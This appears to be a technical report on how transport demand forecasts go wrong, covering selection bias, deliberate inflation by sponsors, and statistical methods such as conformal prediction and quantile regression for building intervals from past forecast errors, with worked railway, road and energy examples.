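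Gibbons and Macfarlane varied the coefficients for mode and destination choice in a model of Roanoke, Virginia. This changed the model's measures of travel difficulty and of each mode's attractiveness by about 10 percent, but traffic on busy roads by only about 1 percent. They suggest that the road network left little room for traffic to change. They also kept the number of trips from each zone fixed. The result may not reassure a railway investor. If 98 percent of travellers drive and 2 percent take the train, moving one traveller in a hundred from train to car raises car traffic by about 1 percent but halves train ridership.

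Comparing old forecasts with outcomes gives another estimate of how much inputs matter. The National Academies describe a study of eight national forecasts of Swedish car traffic made between 1975 and 2009. Replacing the assumed values of five inputs with the actual ones reduced the typical error by about four-fifths, from 0.64 to 0.12. Correcting the fuel price helped most. But a national total doesn't show errors in where people travel, and those errors matter more for a single project.

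The Dutch simulation produced narrower intervals than actual errors justify. If its results follow a normal curve, 90 percent of outcomes for the new A16 link should be within 20 percent of the forecast in one direction of travel and within 26 percent in the other. In the National Academies' road database, which includes many routine projects, the 90 percent range was 38 percent below to 37 percent above forecast. The Dutch forecast also looked 25 years ahead, which should have made its interval wider. In a 2011 survey by Robert Bain, forecasters expected predictions for a new road to be accurate to within 42.5 percent after 20 years.

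### How selection turns spread into bias

Choosing among forecasts is a second source of error, even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose a government compares ten proposed railways, each of which would attract 100,000 passengers a day. The forecasts are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30,000. The government builds the railway with the highest forecast. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winning forecast averages about 146,000. The railway then attracts 100,000 passengers, about 30 percent fewer than forecast.

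The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Its size depends on the number of candidates and the spread of the errors. The last column of the table shows how often a forecaster's 90 percent interval would contain actual demand for the winning project if such intervals contained actual demand for 90 percent of all candidates.

| Candidates | Winning forecast, error of 15,000 | Winning forecast, error of 30,000 | Coverage of the winner's 90% interval |
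|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 108,000 | 117,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 117,000 | 135,000 | 77% |
| 10 | 123,000 | 146,000 | 60% |
| 20 | 128,000 | 156,000 | 36% |

With ten candidates, actual demand falls below the winner's interval 40 percent of the time. An investor who saw only the winning project would reasonably conclude that the forecaster was overconfident. Selection also makes the errors look more alike, because the winning forecasts have a standard deviation of about 18,000 instead of 30,000. A database of completed projects would therefore show a large bias and too little spread.

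Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made the same argument about transport projects in 2013. Voulgaris (2017), in *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes*, illustrates it with 16 hypothetical proposals, of which a government builds only those with forecasts above a threshold. The forecasts for all 16 are unbiased, but those for the completed projects are too high on average, because the government rejects many proposals whose forecasts are too low. In the railway example, half of the proposals would pass a threshold of 100,000, and their average forecast would be 124,000.

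The effect is weaker if the candidates differ in true demand, because the highest forecast then often belongs to a project with high demand. If true demand also varied with a standard deviation of 30,000, the winner's shortfall would average about 20 percent. Shared errors weaken the effect too. If all ten forecasts come from one model that overestimates population growth, the mistake raises every forecast and doesn't help any project win. When shared errors make up half of the error variance, the winning forecast averages 133,000 instead of 146,000. They are still a risk to the investor, because they don't cancel out across projects.

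Bidding for private toll roads creates a related problem. Companies bidding to run the same road each make a forecast, and the most optimistic company can afford to offer the most. The National Academies cite a study of 49 toll road concessions that found a strong "winner's curse" of this kind.

Selection alone probably can't explain the A-Train's benchmark. The 61 railways carried 59 percent of their forecast passengers on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. If planners had always picked the best-looking of ten equal candidates, forecast errors would need a standard deviation of about 48 percent of true demand to produce that average. The ratios of actual to forecast passengers on the chosen railways would then have a standard deviation of only about 10 percentage points. Later shocks and differences between projects would add some spread. But many governments choose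 from fewer than ten railways, and the errors would then have to be even larger to produce the same average.

### The case for deliberate inflation

Flyvbjerg argues that planners and promoters often overestimate demand and underestimate costs on purpose, so that their project wins approval and money ahead of its rivals. He calls this strategic misrepresentation. In the railway example, a sponsor that added 30,000 passengers to an honest forecast would raise its chance of having the highest of the ten forecasts from 10 percent to about 34 percent, if the other nine sponsors stayed honest.

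Flyvbjerg reaches this conclusion largely by ruling out alternatives. Honest technical mistakes should produce errors that average about zero, but the average differed from zero in four of the five sets of cost and demand forecasts that Flyvbjerg examined, all except road traffic. Better data and methods should also have made forecasts more accurate over several decades, but Flyvbjerg found no improvement. Unconscious optimism fits the data better, but Flyvbjerg doubts that a profession whose work is open to criticism and review would repeat the same mistake for decades.

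Selection weakens the first two arguments. Among completed projects, honest forecasts can be too high on average, and they will stay that way as long as the errors remain large and governments favour high forecasts. Better models would help only by reducing the errors. The argument about learning holds only if forecasters find out how accurate they were, which is rare for large projects. Even if Flyvbjerg had ruled out every innocent explanation, we couldn't tell what a forecaster intended from the size of the error.

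Interviews provide more direct but still ambiguous evidence. Voulgaris reports in Transfers Magazine that clients and employers may pressure forecasters, openly or implicitly. One consultant called earlier modelling practice "bad to the point of being almost criminal or fraudulent". But the consultant was describing poor models, which can result from carelessness as well as deceit.

One forecaster described a habit that falls between the two. Staff search the model for mistakes when forecast ridership looks too low, but may accept the forecast when it looks high. Suppose the correct forecast is 100,000, and mistakes are equally likely to add or subtract 20,000. If staff correct every mistake that lowers the forecast but none that raises it, half of the forecasts will be 100,000 and half will be 120,000. The average will be 10 percent too high, even though every correction was justified.

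Forecasts tend to be too high for railways and toll roads but not for free roads, and several explanations fit this pattern. Forecasts often help decide whether a railway or toll road gets built, so sponsors have more reason to inflate them. But the National Academies point out that selection would produce the same pattern if governments fund free roads regardless of the forecast. A third possibility is that forecasters everywhere failed to anticipate rising car ownership and suburban growth, which moved travellers from trains to roads.

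Norwegian toll roads provide some evidence that incentives matter. Across 68 of them, traffic was on average only 4 percent higher than forecast. The researchers credit a system in which one organisation oversees all the forecasts, uses standard software and has little or no reason to exaggerate. Because these features occur together, the low error could be due to experience and consistent methods as much as to incentives. An earlier study of 50 Norwegian roads, described by Gibbons and Macfarlane, found that forecasts were on average 2.5 percent too high for toll roads and 19 percent too low for free roads. That study's researchers thought closer scrutiny had made the toll road forecasts more accurate.

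### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A useful test would compare sponsors' forecasts with independent ones for every proposal, including those the government rejects. If sponsors are honest and selection causes the bias, the two sets of forecasts should have about the same average across all proposals. If sponsors inflate their numbers, their forecasts should be higher even for rejected proposals. To distinguish deliberate inflation from unconscious optimism, researchers would also need earlier model runs, the reasons for each change and any instructions from the client.

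Another test would keep the approval rule but have an agency with no stake in the project make the forecast. Selection would still favour forecasts that were too high by chance, but deliberate inflation should largely disappear. Looking only at projects that the government had already decided to build would be less informative, since both explanations predict little bias when the forecast can't affect approval.

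Federal transit funding in the United States comes closest to such a test, because the incentives changed over time. Voulgaris concluded from the interviews with transit professionals that the perceived purpose of forecasts had shifted from promoting projects to making the competition for federal money fair, and eventually to helping with local decisions. An agency that uses a forecast to make its own decision has more reason to want an accurate one. Forecasts became more accurate over the same period, which Voulgaris attributes partly to this shift and partly to shorter construction times.

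But the technology also changed. In 2003, the Federal Transit Administration introduced a program called Summit to calculate travel time savings. It also produced detailed reports on each ridership forecast, which exposed faults that forecasters had been unable to find in their models. A federal official recalled "all sorts of unintended things happening" in the models. The reports would have helped whether the main problem was honest error, which forecasters could now correct, or deceit, which became harder to hide.

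The change in federal rules could also have weakened selection, though its effect may have been small. Between 2001 and 2012, the agency ranked projects by a measure that included time savings for existing passengers, so a forecast that was too high by chance should have given a project less of an advantage. But one consultant compared the old and new measures and was surprised to find that the same projects generally did well under both.

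The interviews can't show which explanation mattered most, because incentives, software and the selection rule all changed within a few years. The federal programme now requires sponsors to archive their forecasts at two planning stages and again when the government decides on funding. This will help researchers see when a forecast rose and which assumptions changed. But the requirement covers only projects that receive funding, so the archive will lack the rejected proposals that researchers need to measure selection.

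## How can past forecast errors be used to widen an interval?

A forecaster can allow for the size of past errors without knowing whether selection, optimism or deceit caused them. The width of an error-based interval comes from the errors of earlier forecasts instead of from a model's inputs or a person's judgement. The simplest method needs only a list of past actual-to-forecast ratios. More detailed methods fit the interval to the new project, but they need more data and stronger assumptions.

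### Multiplying the forecast by past ratios

The simplest method multiplies the new forecast by percentiles of the ratios in the reference class, as Flyvbjerg did for the A-Train. Suppose a new railway has a forecast of 10 million passengers, and 19 comparable railways had these ratios:

0.25, 0.32, 0.38, 0.43, 0.47, 0.52, 0.56, 0.60, 0.64, 0.68, 0.73, 0.77, 0.82, 0.87, 0.92, 0.98, 1.05, 1.15, 1.30

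The median ratio, 0.68, lowers the central estimate to 6.8 million. The lowest and highest ratios give limits of 2.5 and 13.0 million, so the same calculation corrects both the central estimate and the width of the interval.

Demand has a 5 percent chance of falling below 2.5 million if the new railway is exchangeable with the other 19. Exchangeable means that swapping the new railway with any of the others would not change the probabilities. Its ratio is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it has a one-in-20 chance of being the lowest. With n past projects, the chance is 1/(n + 1). A one-sided 95 percent bound therefore needs at least 19 past projects, and a 99 percent bound needs at least 99. With more projects, the forecaster doesn't have to use the very lowest ratio. For a risk of α, the bound is the kth-lowest ratio, where:

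k = α(n + 1), rounded down

For the 61 railways in the A-Train's benchmark and a risk of 5 percent, k is 3.

Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof, which holds for any error distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that with too few past cases, the method returns an interval that contains every possible outcome. For a railway with 18 comparable projects, the method could guarantee a risk of 5 percent or less that ridership falls below the lower bound only if that bound were zero passengers.

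A forecaster can combine a lower and an upper bound into an interval. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) shows that if each bound has a 5 percent risk, the interval contains the outcome at least 90 percent of the time. In the example, the interval is 2.5 to 13.0 million passengers. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) describes a version that ranks errors by size, ignoring direction, and puts the same margin on both sides of the forecast. For the 19 railways, the margin would be 68 percent and the interval 3.2 to 16.8 million. This interval also has 90 percent coverage, but the two largest errors are both shortfalls, so almost all of the remaining risk is that demand falls below the interval. The chance of fewer than 3.2 million passengers is about 10 percent, twice what a lender would assume from a symmetric 90 percent interval.

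The 5 percent risk is an average over all possible samples of 19 railways. In any one sample, the lowest ratio may by chance be too high. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage. With 19 projects, the true risk of falling below the bound has a 13.5 percent chance of being more than 10 percent. With 99 projects, that chance falls to 2.5 percent. A lender who wants to be 95 percent sure that the true risk is no higher than 5 percent needs at least 59 past projects, and with exactly 59 would have to use the lowest ratio as the bound.

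Forecasters with fewer than 19 projects can still calculate a useful bound if they assume a shape for the errors. For example, five railways might have ratios of actual to forecast demand of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.10. If such ratios follow a normal curve, the standard small-sample formula gives a 90 percent interval of 0.28 to 1.32, or 2.8 to 13.2 million passengers for a forecast of 10 million. The lower limit is well below the lowest of the five ratios, but it relies on the assumption of a normal curve, which five projects are far too few to test.

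Errors can be exchangeable without being independent. For example, the past forecasts can share a flawed population projection if the new forecast uses it too. But exchangeability fails if all 19 railways opened during a recession and the new one will not, or if forecasting has improved since. It also fails if governments chose the 19 railways because their forecasts were high, while the new one is a proposal that nobody has yet compared with its rivals.

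### Moving the estimate towards the class average

Multiplying by past ratios assumes that errors are proportional to the forecast. If one railway's forecast is twice as high as another's, its estimate and both limits will be twice as high too. This gives the forecast too much weight if it is a poor guide to which railways will be busy. Kahneman and Tversky propose a correction that makes the weight depend on how well predictions have matched outcomes.

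Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average and spread of its outcomes.
3. Ask an expert for an intuitive estimate of the new case.
4. Assess ρ, the correlation between such estimates and outcomes. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the estimates predict outcomes perfectly.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average.

The formulas are:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

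corrected width = class width × √(1 − ρ²)

In their example, an expert at a publishing house predicts that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. With a ρ of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

As the correlation rises, the interval narrows much more slowly than most people expect. A correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8 percent, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found counterintuitive.

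| Correlation (ρ) | Share of the distance from the class average that remains | Width as a share of the class width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 31% |

The same formula can be used to check whether an interval is too narrow. The A-Train sponsors' 90 percent interval was 31 percent as wide as the benchmark's. To justify that width, they would have needed information that predicted the ratio of actual to forecast demand with a correlation of about 0.95.

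The hardest part is estimating ρ. A forecaster can calculate it from records of past predictions and outcomes. Without records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two books would sell more. If the answer is 80 percent of the time, they roughly estimate ρ as 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6. This approximation can be poor. If predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, ordering 80 percent of pairs correctly implies a ρ of 0.81 rather than 0.6, which raises the book's corrected estimate from 8,800 to about 10,500 copies. Experts may also overrate their accuracy, because outcomes seem predictable in hindsight and people remember their successes.

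The formula for the estimate also assumes that predictions have the same average and spread as outcomes. As a partial test, Kahneman and Tversky ask the expert what share of similar manuscripts would have made a stronger impression, and what share of such books sell more than 12,000 copies. If the two shares are about equal, the expert has matched the prediction to the impression without allowing for uncertainty, and the estimate needs correcting.

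Rail forecasts don't meet the assumption, because their average is far above the average outcome. Suppose comparable railways carried 6 million passengers on average, 90 percent of them carried between 2 and 10 million, and ρ is 0.6. The formulas turn a forecast of 10 million into 8.4 million, with an interval of 5.2 to 11.6 million. But if the forecasts for those railways also averaged 10 million, the new forecast is merely average, and the best estimate is 6 million. The general formula allows for this:

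expected demand = average outcome + ρ × (s_actual/s_forecast) × (forecast − average forecast)

Here s_actual and s_forecast are the standard deviations of past outcomes and past forecasts. With this centre, the interval is 2.8 to 9.2 million.

Corrected estimates hardly ever predict an exceptional success, and an expert may object to this. Kahneman and Tversky accept the limitation because forecasters using an imperfect predictor can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. Moving forecasts towards the average also counters the effect of project selection, because it lowers the highest forecasts most.

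The formula for the width assumes a linear relationship and normal distributions, and using it requires enough past cases to estimate the class's extremes. Kahneman and Tversky had tried the procedure and found it feasible, but presented it as a suggestion because nobody had evaluated it systematically.

### Fitting a line to each percentile

Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives every project in a class an interval of the same absolute width, while multiplying each forecast by past ratios of actual to forecast demand gives every project the same percentage width. Road forecast errors grow with the size of the forecast, but less than proportionally, so neither method fits them. Quantile regression estimates how the interval changes with the forecast.

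The National Academies start with a straight line:

actual traffic = α + β × forecast traffic + error

Ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the sum of squared errors, which puts the line at the average outcome for each forecast. Quantile regression minimises the sum of absolute errors, with different weights for errors above and below the line. For the 5th percentile line, a road below the line counts 19 times as much as a road the same distance above it, so the best-fitting line has about 5 percent of roads below it. Each percentile has its own α and β, so the lines can spread apart as forecasts rise, and the method doesn't assume that errors follow a normal curve.

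The National Academies fitted five such lines to their road database. F is the forecast in vehicles per day, and the slopes in the table are rounded.

| Percentile | Line | Forecast of 5,000 | Forecast of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −827 + 0.62F | 2,294 | 24,139 |
| 20th | −434 + 0.81F | 3,612 | 31,936 |
| 50th | 37 + 0.94F | 4,742 | 37,680 |
| 80th | 1,396 + 1.05F | 6,670 | 43,588 |
| 95th | 2,940 + 1.42F | 10,047 | 59,790 |

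For a forecast of 40,000 vehicles, the 90 percent interval runs from 40 percent below the forecast to 49 percent above it, or about 24,000 to 60,000 (the guide's worked example gives 25,000 to 60,000). For a forecast of 5,000, it runs from 54 percent below to 101 percent above. Applying the percentiles for all road segments, 45 percent below and 66 percent above, to both forecasts would make the interval too wide for the larger road (22,000 to 66,400) and too narrow for the smaller one (2,750 to 8,300).

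The median line corrects the centre too, though only slightly. It lowers the forecast of 40,000 to 37,680.

The lines treat each of the database's 3,912 road segments as a separate observation. Segments of the same project tend to have similar errors, so the database contains less information than it would if the segments were unrelated. Hoque averaged each project's segments first and got narrower intervals. The published lines therefore suit a forecast for a single stretch of road better than one for a whole project.

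A fuller version of the model adds facts that the forecaster knows in advance, such as the type of road, the number of years from the forecast to the opening and the unemployment rate. Each one raises or lowers a percentile by a share of the forecast. For example, each extra year raises the 5th percentile by 0.6 percent of the forecast and the 95th by 2 percent, so the interval is wider when the opening is further away.

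Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy*, apply this model to an existing main road with a forecast of 30,000 vehicles a day. The forecaster used a travel model to look five years ahead, at a time when unemployment was 4 percent. The 90 percent interval is 19,000 to 36,000, or 20,000 to 39,000 if the forecast looks ten years ahead. If the forecaster had extended past traffic growth instead of using a travel model, the published coefficients would give about 17,500 to 42,200 for the ten-year forecast, although the paper's worked example gives 21,000 to 46,000.

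### When percentile lines cross

The National Academies demonstrate the fuller model with a new freeway. An agency used a travel model to forecast 50,000 vehicles a day in ten years' time, when unemployment was 4 percent. For the 5th percentile, the published coefficients give a slope of:

0.70464 − 0.0058 × 4 + 0.00586 × 10 + 0.09326 + 0.06756 = 0.90086

The terms after the first are for unemployment, the ten years, the new road and the travel model. The model also has an intercept of −182 and an extra coefficient for forecast traffic above 30,000:

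5th percentile = −182 + 0.90086 × 50,000 + 0.02375 × 20,000 = 45,336

The same calculation gives the other percentiles:

| Percentile | Traffic on the new freeway |
|---|---|
| 5th | 45,300 |
| 20th | 44,500 |
| 50th | 48,100 |
| 80th | 53,600 |
| 95th | 57,700 |

The calculated 5th percentile (45,300) is higher than the 20th (44,500), which is impossible because traffic can't be more likely to fall below the lower number. The agency in the example publishes only the 60 percent interval, 45,000 to 54,000. This agrees with the calculated 20th and 80th percentiles, but it leaves out the 5th, so readers can't see the problem.

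Statisticians call this quantile crossing. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) traces discussion of it back to 1982. Crossing happens because researchers usually fit each percentile separately, so nothing keeps the lines in order. The lines may cross because of sampling error or because straight lines are the wrong shape for the data.

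Sampling error could easily explain the freeway result. The two percentiles are only about 800 vehicles apart, while the standard error of the new-road coefficient alone is about 1,100 vehicles for the 5th percentile. The new-road and travel-model effects together raise the 5th percentile by 16 percent of the forecast, but the 20th by only 2 percent. The regression adds these effects even if few roads in the data have the same combination of features.

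The National Academies' appendix gives another example, for a new road two years ahead. Its 5th percentile is higher than its 20th for every forecast from 10,000 to 60,000 vehicles, which the text doesn't mention. The example also describes the road as a minor arterial but omits the coefficient for arterials, so its results are for a freeway. Including the coefficient puts the 5th percentile below the 20th, but the 95th then falls below the 80th for forecasts of 55,000 and 60,000. The 60 percent interval for a forecast of 45,000 drops from 36,700–43,700 to 33,900–39,900, so an agency that relied on the printed table would overestimate the traffic on such a road.

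There are several remedies for crossing:

- **Sorting.** Chernozhukov and colleagues calculate many closely spaced percentiles and put them in increasing order. They prove that the sorted curve is closer to the true one than the original.
- **One shape for all projects.** The statistician Xuming He proposed a model in which the error distribution can shift and stretch but otherwise keeps its shape. Its percentiles can't cross, but many datasets don't fit the model.
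- **Fitting the lines together.** Researchers can estimate all the percentiles at once and require them to stay in order. *Nonparametric Quantile Regression* (2022) develops a version for flexible curves.
- **Smoothing the penalty.** *Solution to the Non-Monotonicity and Crossing Problems in Quantile Regression* (2021) rounds off the sharp corner in the penalty for errors. This makes crossing less common.

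If only the five freeway percentiles are available, sorting them swaps the lowest two, so the 5th percentile becomes 44,500. This still implies only a 5 percent chance of a shortfall of 11 percent or more. For a forecast of 50,000, the simple model puts the 5th percentile at about 30,400, a shortfall of 39 percent. The fuller model therefore gives a new freeway ten years ahead a much narrower interval than the simple model gives the average road of its size.

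That is hard to believe, because a new road has no current traffic for forecasters to start from. Hoque also calls the result for new roads counterintuitive and suggests that forecasters may take more care with them. Missing information is another possible cause, because the database doesn't record how forecasters produced 676 of the 1,291 project forecasts, and the model has no separate term for those projects. Until there are more data on new freeways, a lender would be safer using the simple model's interval.

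### Correcting the lines with projects held back

Conformal prediction can correct fitted lines that are too close together. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a paper on predicting the behaviour of materials, sets out the method. For roads, the forecaster would fit the lines to some projects and hold back the rest. Each project held back gets a score for how far its traffic was outside its interval, or a negative score if it was inside:

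score = max(lower limit − actual, actual − upper limit)

For a 90 percent interval, the forecaster ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of roads held back. With 19 roads, this is the 18th score. If that score is 12 percent of the forecast, the forecaster moves each end of the new interval outward by 12 percent of the new forecast. The freeway's interval would then run from about 39,300 to 63,700.

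The correction protects against a badly fitting model, but it still requires the projects to be exchangeable. It also guarantees coverage only on average across all kinds of road. If most of the projects held back are repaving jobs, the corrected interval may still be much too narrow for a new freeway.

### Percentile lines for transit

Hoque also fitted percentile lines to US transit forecasts. For a forecast of 15,000 passengers a day, the simple model gives a median of about 9,200 and a 90 percent interval of 3,700 to 19,200. The fuller model gives a wider interval of 1,600 to 26,200 for a light-rail line that serves a city centre and opened in 2019, with ridership measured two years later.

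The transit intervals are less reliable than the road ones because the transit database is much smaller. With about 136 projects, only about seven lie below the 5th percentile line. In the fuller model, the forecast has almost no effect of its own on the 5th percentile (its coefficient is 0.005, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A forecaster with so little data could reasonably choose a simpler method.

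The National Academies recommend that agencies fit lines to their own records where possible and treat the published ones as a default. An agency whose forecasts have been accurate would then get a narrower interval. But an agency with 40 completed roads has only about two below its 5th percentile line, which is too few to estimate the line reliably, so it would have to choose between its own records and a larger set of data from elsewhere.

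### Simulation with historical errors

The Monte Carlo simulations described earlier vary a model's inputs. A forecaster can instead draw the total error in demand from past projects. For each run, the computer picks one past project's ratio of actual to forecast demand and multiplies the new forecast by it.

If demand is the only uncertain quantity, the forecaster can count past ratios directly, and a simulation would only approximate the result. For example, if the invented railway with a forecast of 10 million passengers needs 7 million to repay its loans, 10 of the 19 past ratios are below the required 0.7, so it has about a 53 percent chance of falling short. A simulation is useful when demand has to be combined with other uncertain quantities, such as construction costs or the opening date. If cost overruns and demand shortfalls tend to occur together, the forecaster can draw both from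 the same past project to preserve the link.

Salling and Leleur (2015), in *Transport Project Evaluation*, used historical errors to assess four designs for a tunnel or bridge between Elsinore in Denmark and Helsingborg in Sweden. They raised the construction costs to allow for past overruns. Then they drew 2,000 demand errors, adjusted the travel time savings and ticket revenue for each, and counted how often each design broke even, meaning its benefits at least equaled its costs. A rail tunnel for passengers had benefits of 1.15 times its costs before any correction, but it broke even in only 14 percent of the runs. A road bridge, with benefits of 2.63 times its costs, broke even in all of them.

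These results depend heavily on the error distributions. Salling and Leleur used a smooth curve defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For rail these were 90 percent below forecast, 37 percent below and 68 percent above. The curve's average, which gives the most likely value four times the weight of each limit, is 28 percent below forecast. The rail projects in the database they describe averaged only 13.5 percent below. The curve also tapers towards its limits, so its 5th percentile is a shortfall of about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the 61 railways in the A-Train's benchmark.

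The database had only 15 bridges and tunnels, so Salling and Leleur used errors from ordinary roads for the road bridge. Traffic on those roads averaged 16 percent above forecast, while traffic on the 15 bridges and tunnels averaged 19 percent below. The choice of reference class may therefore partly explain the bridge's perfect score. *Combining Reference Class Forecasting with Overconfidence Theory for Better Risk Assessment* (Leleur, Salling and colleagues, 2015) uses a database from the same research project in a simulation that also draws on the psychology of overconfidence.

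### When to shift the centre

Past errors always provide information about an interval's width, even when they don't justify lowering its centre. To widen an interval without shifting it, the forecaster divides each past ratio by the class's mean ratio (0.71 for the 19 railways), then multiplies the forecast by the result.

| Treatment of the forecast of 10 million | Average estimate | 90% interval |
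|---|---|---|
| Widen only | 10.0 million | 3.5 to 18.4 million |
| Shift and widen | 7.1 million | 2.5 to 13.0 million |
| Shift twice by mistake, and widen | 5.0 million | 1.8 to 9.2 million |

Shifting the interval makes sense if the bias is large compared with the uncertainty about it. The 19 railways fell 29 percent short on average, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. For the five railways in the earlier example, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean ratio runs from 0.52 to 1.08, so their forecasts may have been far too high or slightly too low. A lender with so little evidence could calculate the interval with and without the shift and check whether the loan is safe in both cases.

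For an ordinary toll-free road, the median correction of about 6 percent is small compared with the width of the 90 percent interval, so most of the adjustment comes from widening the interval. A railway's interval usually needs both a median correction and widening.

The forecaster should also check whether the bias still applies. In the US transit data, the average shortfall roughly halved after 2000, but the spread did not shrink. An agency in a similar position could use recent projects to set the centre of the interval and a longer record to set its width. It should then measure the spread around each period's own average, because the change in the average would otherwise make the interval too wide.

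### Counting each risk once

In the last row of the table, a sponsor has already lowered the forecast to 7.1 million to correct for bias, and a lender multiplies this by the original ratios. This corrects the same bias twice, and the interval's upper limit falls below the sponsor's original forecast, even though 3 of the 19 railways exceeded their own forecasts. A lender should therefore ask for the uncorrected forecast, or use ratios calculated from forecasts corrected in the same way.

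Past errors already include the effects of wrong assumptions about population, fuel prices and the economy. Hoque points out that the road data include the 2008 financial crisis. A forecaster who adds a simulation of these inputs to the historical spread counts their effects twice. For example, combining a historical standard deviation of 33 percent with a simulated one of 29 percent gives 44 percent if the two are independent, but that figure would be right only if the past errors did not already include the simulated risks.

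The Elsinore–Helsingborg study shows how adding scenarios to past forecast errors can make the results harder to interpret. Salling and Leleur added high and low scenarios for economic growth and cross-border integration to historical errors that already reflected unexpected changes in growth. For the rail tunnel, the most likely benefit was 21 percent below forecast in the low scenario, a smaller shortfall than the 37 percent in the central scenario, because the low scenario's figure replaced the historical one instead of adjusting it. The average benefit was almost the same in both scenarios, but the chance of breaking even fell from 14 percent in the central scenario to 5 percent in the low one, mainly because the low scenario cut off the best outcomes.

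Some risks need to be added to the historical interval because no past project faced them. Hoque gives the example of how self-driving vehicles might affect a forecast for 2040. Past errors can't show how likely or how large such an effect is, so the forecaster can present it as a separate scenario and leave the interval's stated probability unchanged.

The lender must also treat ramp-up the same way in the forecast and the past ratios. If the ratios are first-year counts divided by first-year forecasts, the lender should multiply them by the new project's first-year forecast. If they are first-year counts divided by forecasts of full demand, they already include the slow start, so the lender should multiply them by the new project's forecast of full demand.

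## Do wider intervals match outcomes better?

An interval built from past errors will contain more outcomes than a narrow one simply because it is wider. To test whether it is also better, an evaluator must score it on outcomes that were not used to set its limits, and the score must penalize width. Most such tests use energy forecasts. Fewer cover construction and transport projects, and most of those concern costs instead of demand.

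### How to score an interval

The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, and a lower score is better. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.10, so missing the interval by some distance adds 20 times as much to the score as the same amount of width. The table shows the scores of two intervals for the A-Train's ratio of actual to forecast demand.

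| Actual-to-forecast ratio | Sponsors' interval, 0.85 to 1.15 | Benchmark interval, 0.15 to 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.30 + 20 × 0.38 = 7.9 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The narrow interval performs better if demand meets the forecast, but worse if the ratio of actual to forecast demand is below about 0.82, as it was for more than three-quarters of the benchmark's railways.

With a multiplier of 20, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the limits they believe. Suppose a forecaster lowers the bottom limit by 0.01. This adds 0.01 to the score every time and subtracts 0.20 whenever demand falls below the new limit. The change lowers the average score only if demand falls below the new limit in more than one in 20 projects. The same reasoning applies to the top limit, so the average score is lowest when demand has a 5 percent chance of falling below the interval and a 5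 percent chance of exceeding it.

If ratios followed a normal curve with the benchmark's mean and standard deviation, the sponsors' interval would score 6.4 on average and the benchmark's 1.4. This comparison favors the benchmark because its limits come from the same 61 railways, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of any set of outcomes contain about 90 percent of that set. A fair test would set the limits from earlier forecasts and score them on later ones.

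Some researchers score the whole distribution instead of one interval, using the continuous ranked probability score:

score = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution, and E means the average. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probabilities to 6 and 10 million passengers, and the actual number is 6 million. Draws from the prediction are on average 2 million away from the outcome. Two draws also differ from each other by 2 million on average, and half of that is subtracted, so the score is 2 − 1, or 1 million. A point forecast of 10 million would score 4 million, its absolute error.

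### Official ranges for US energy

National energy demand can fall as far short of a forecast as railway ridership does. Berkeley Lab describes a study that extended two decades of growth at 3.6 percent a year to forecast that the United States would use 201 exajoules in 2000. Actual use was 105 exajoules, 48 percent below the forecast.

The US Energy Information Administration publishes long-term projections in its Annual Energy Outlook, with a reference case and higher and lower scenarios. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared the 1983, 1985 and 1987 outlooks with what happened in 1990 in about 180 sectors that produce or consume energy. The agency gave no probabilities for its ranges, so Shlyakhter treated them as 68 percent intervals, which puts each limit one standard deviation from the reference case. On a normal curve, only 0.3 percent of outcomes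 would miss the reference case by more than three standard deviations, but the curve Shlyakhter fitted to the data implies about 35 percent.

That figure excludes about a quarter of the sectors, where the miss was more than 100 times the distance to the limit. Counting them raises the share to about half. The errors were roughly symmetric, so the ranges were mainly too narrow rather than off-centre. Three-year projections had somewhat smaller errors than seven-year ones, but their ranges were also narrower, and large misses relative to the range were about as common.

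Shlyakhter's curve allows for forecasters misjudging the standard deviation. It assumes the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by a random factor of at least 1. Mixing normal curves of different widths in this way produces much heavier tails than a single normal curve has. The curves fitted to the energy data and to United Nations population projections imply that a 95 percent interval should be more than four times as wide as one calculated with the normal formula.

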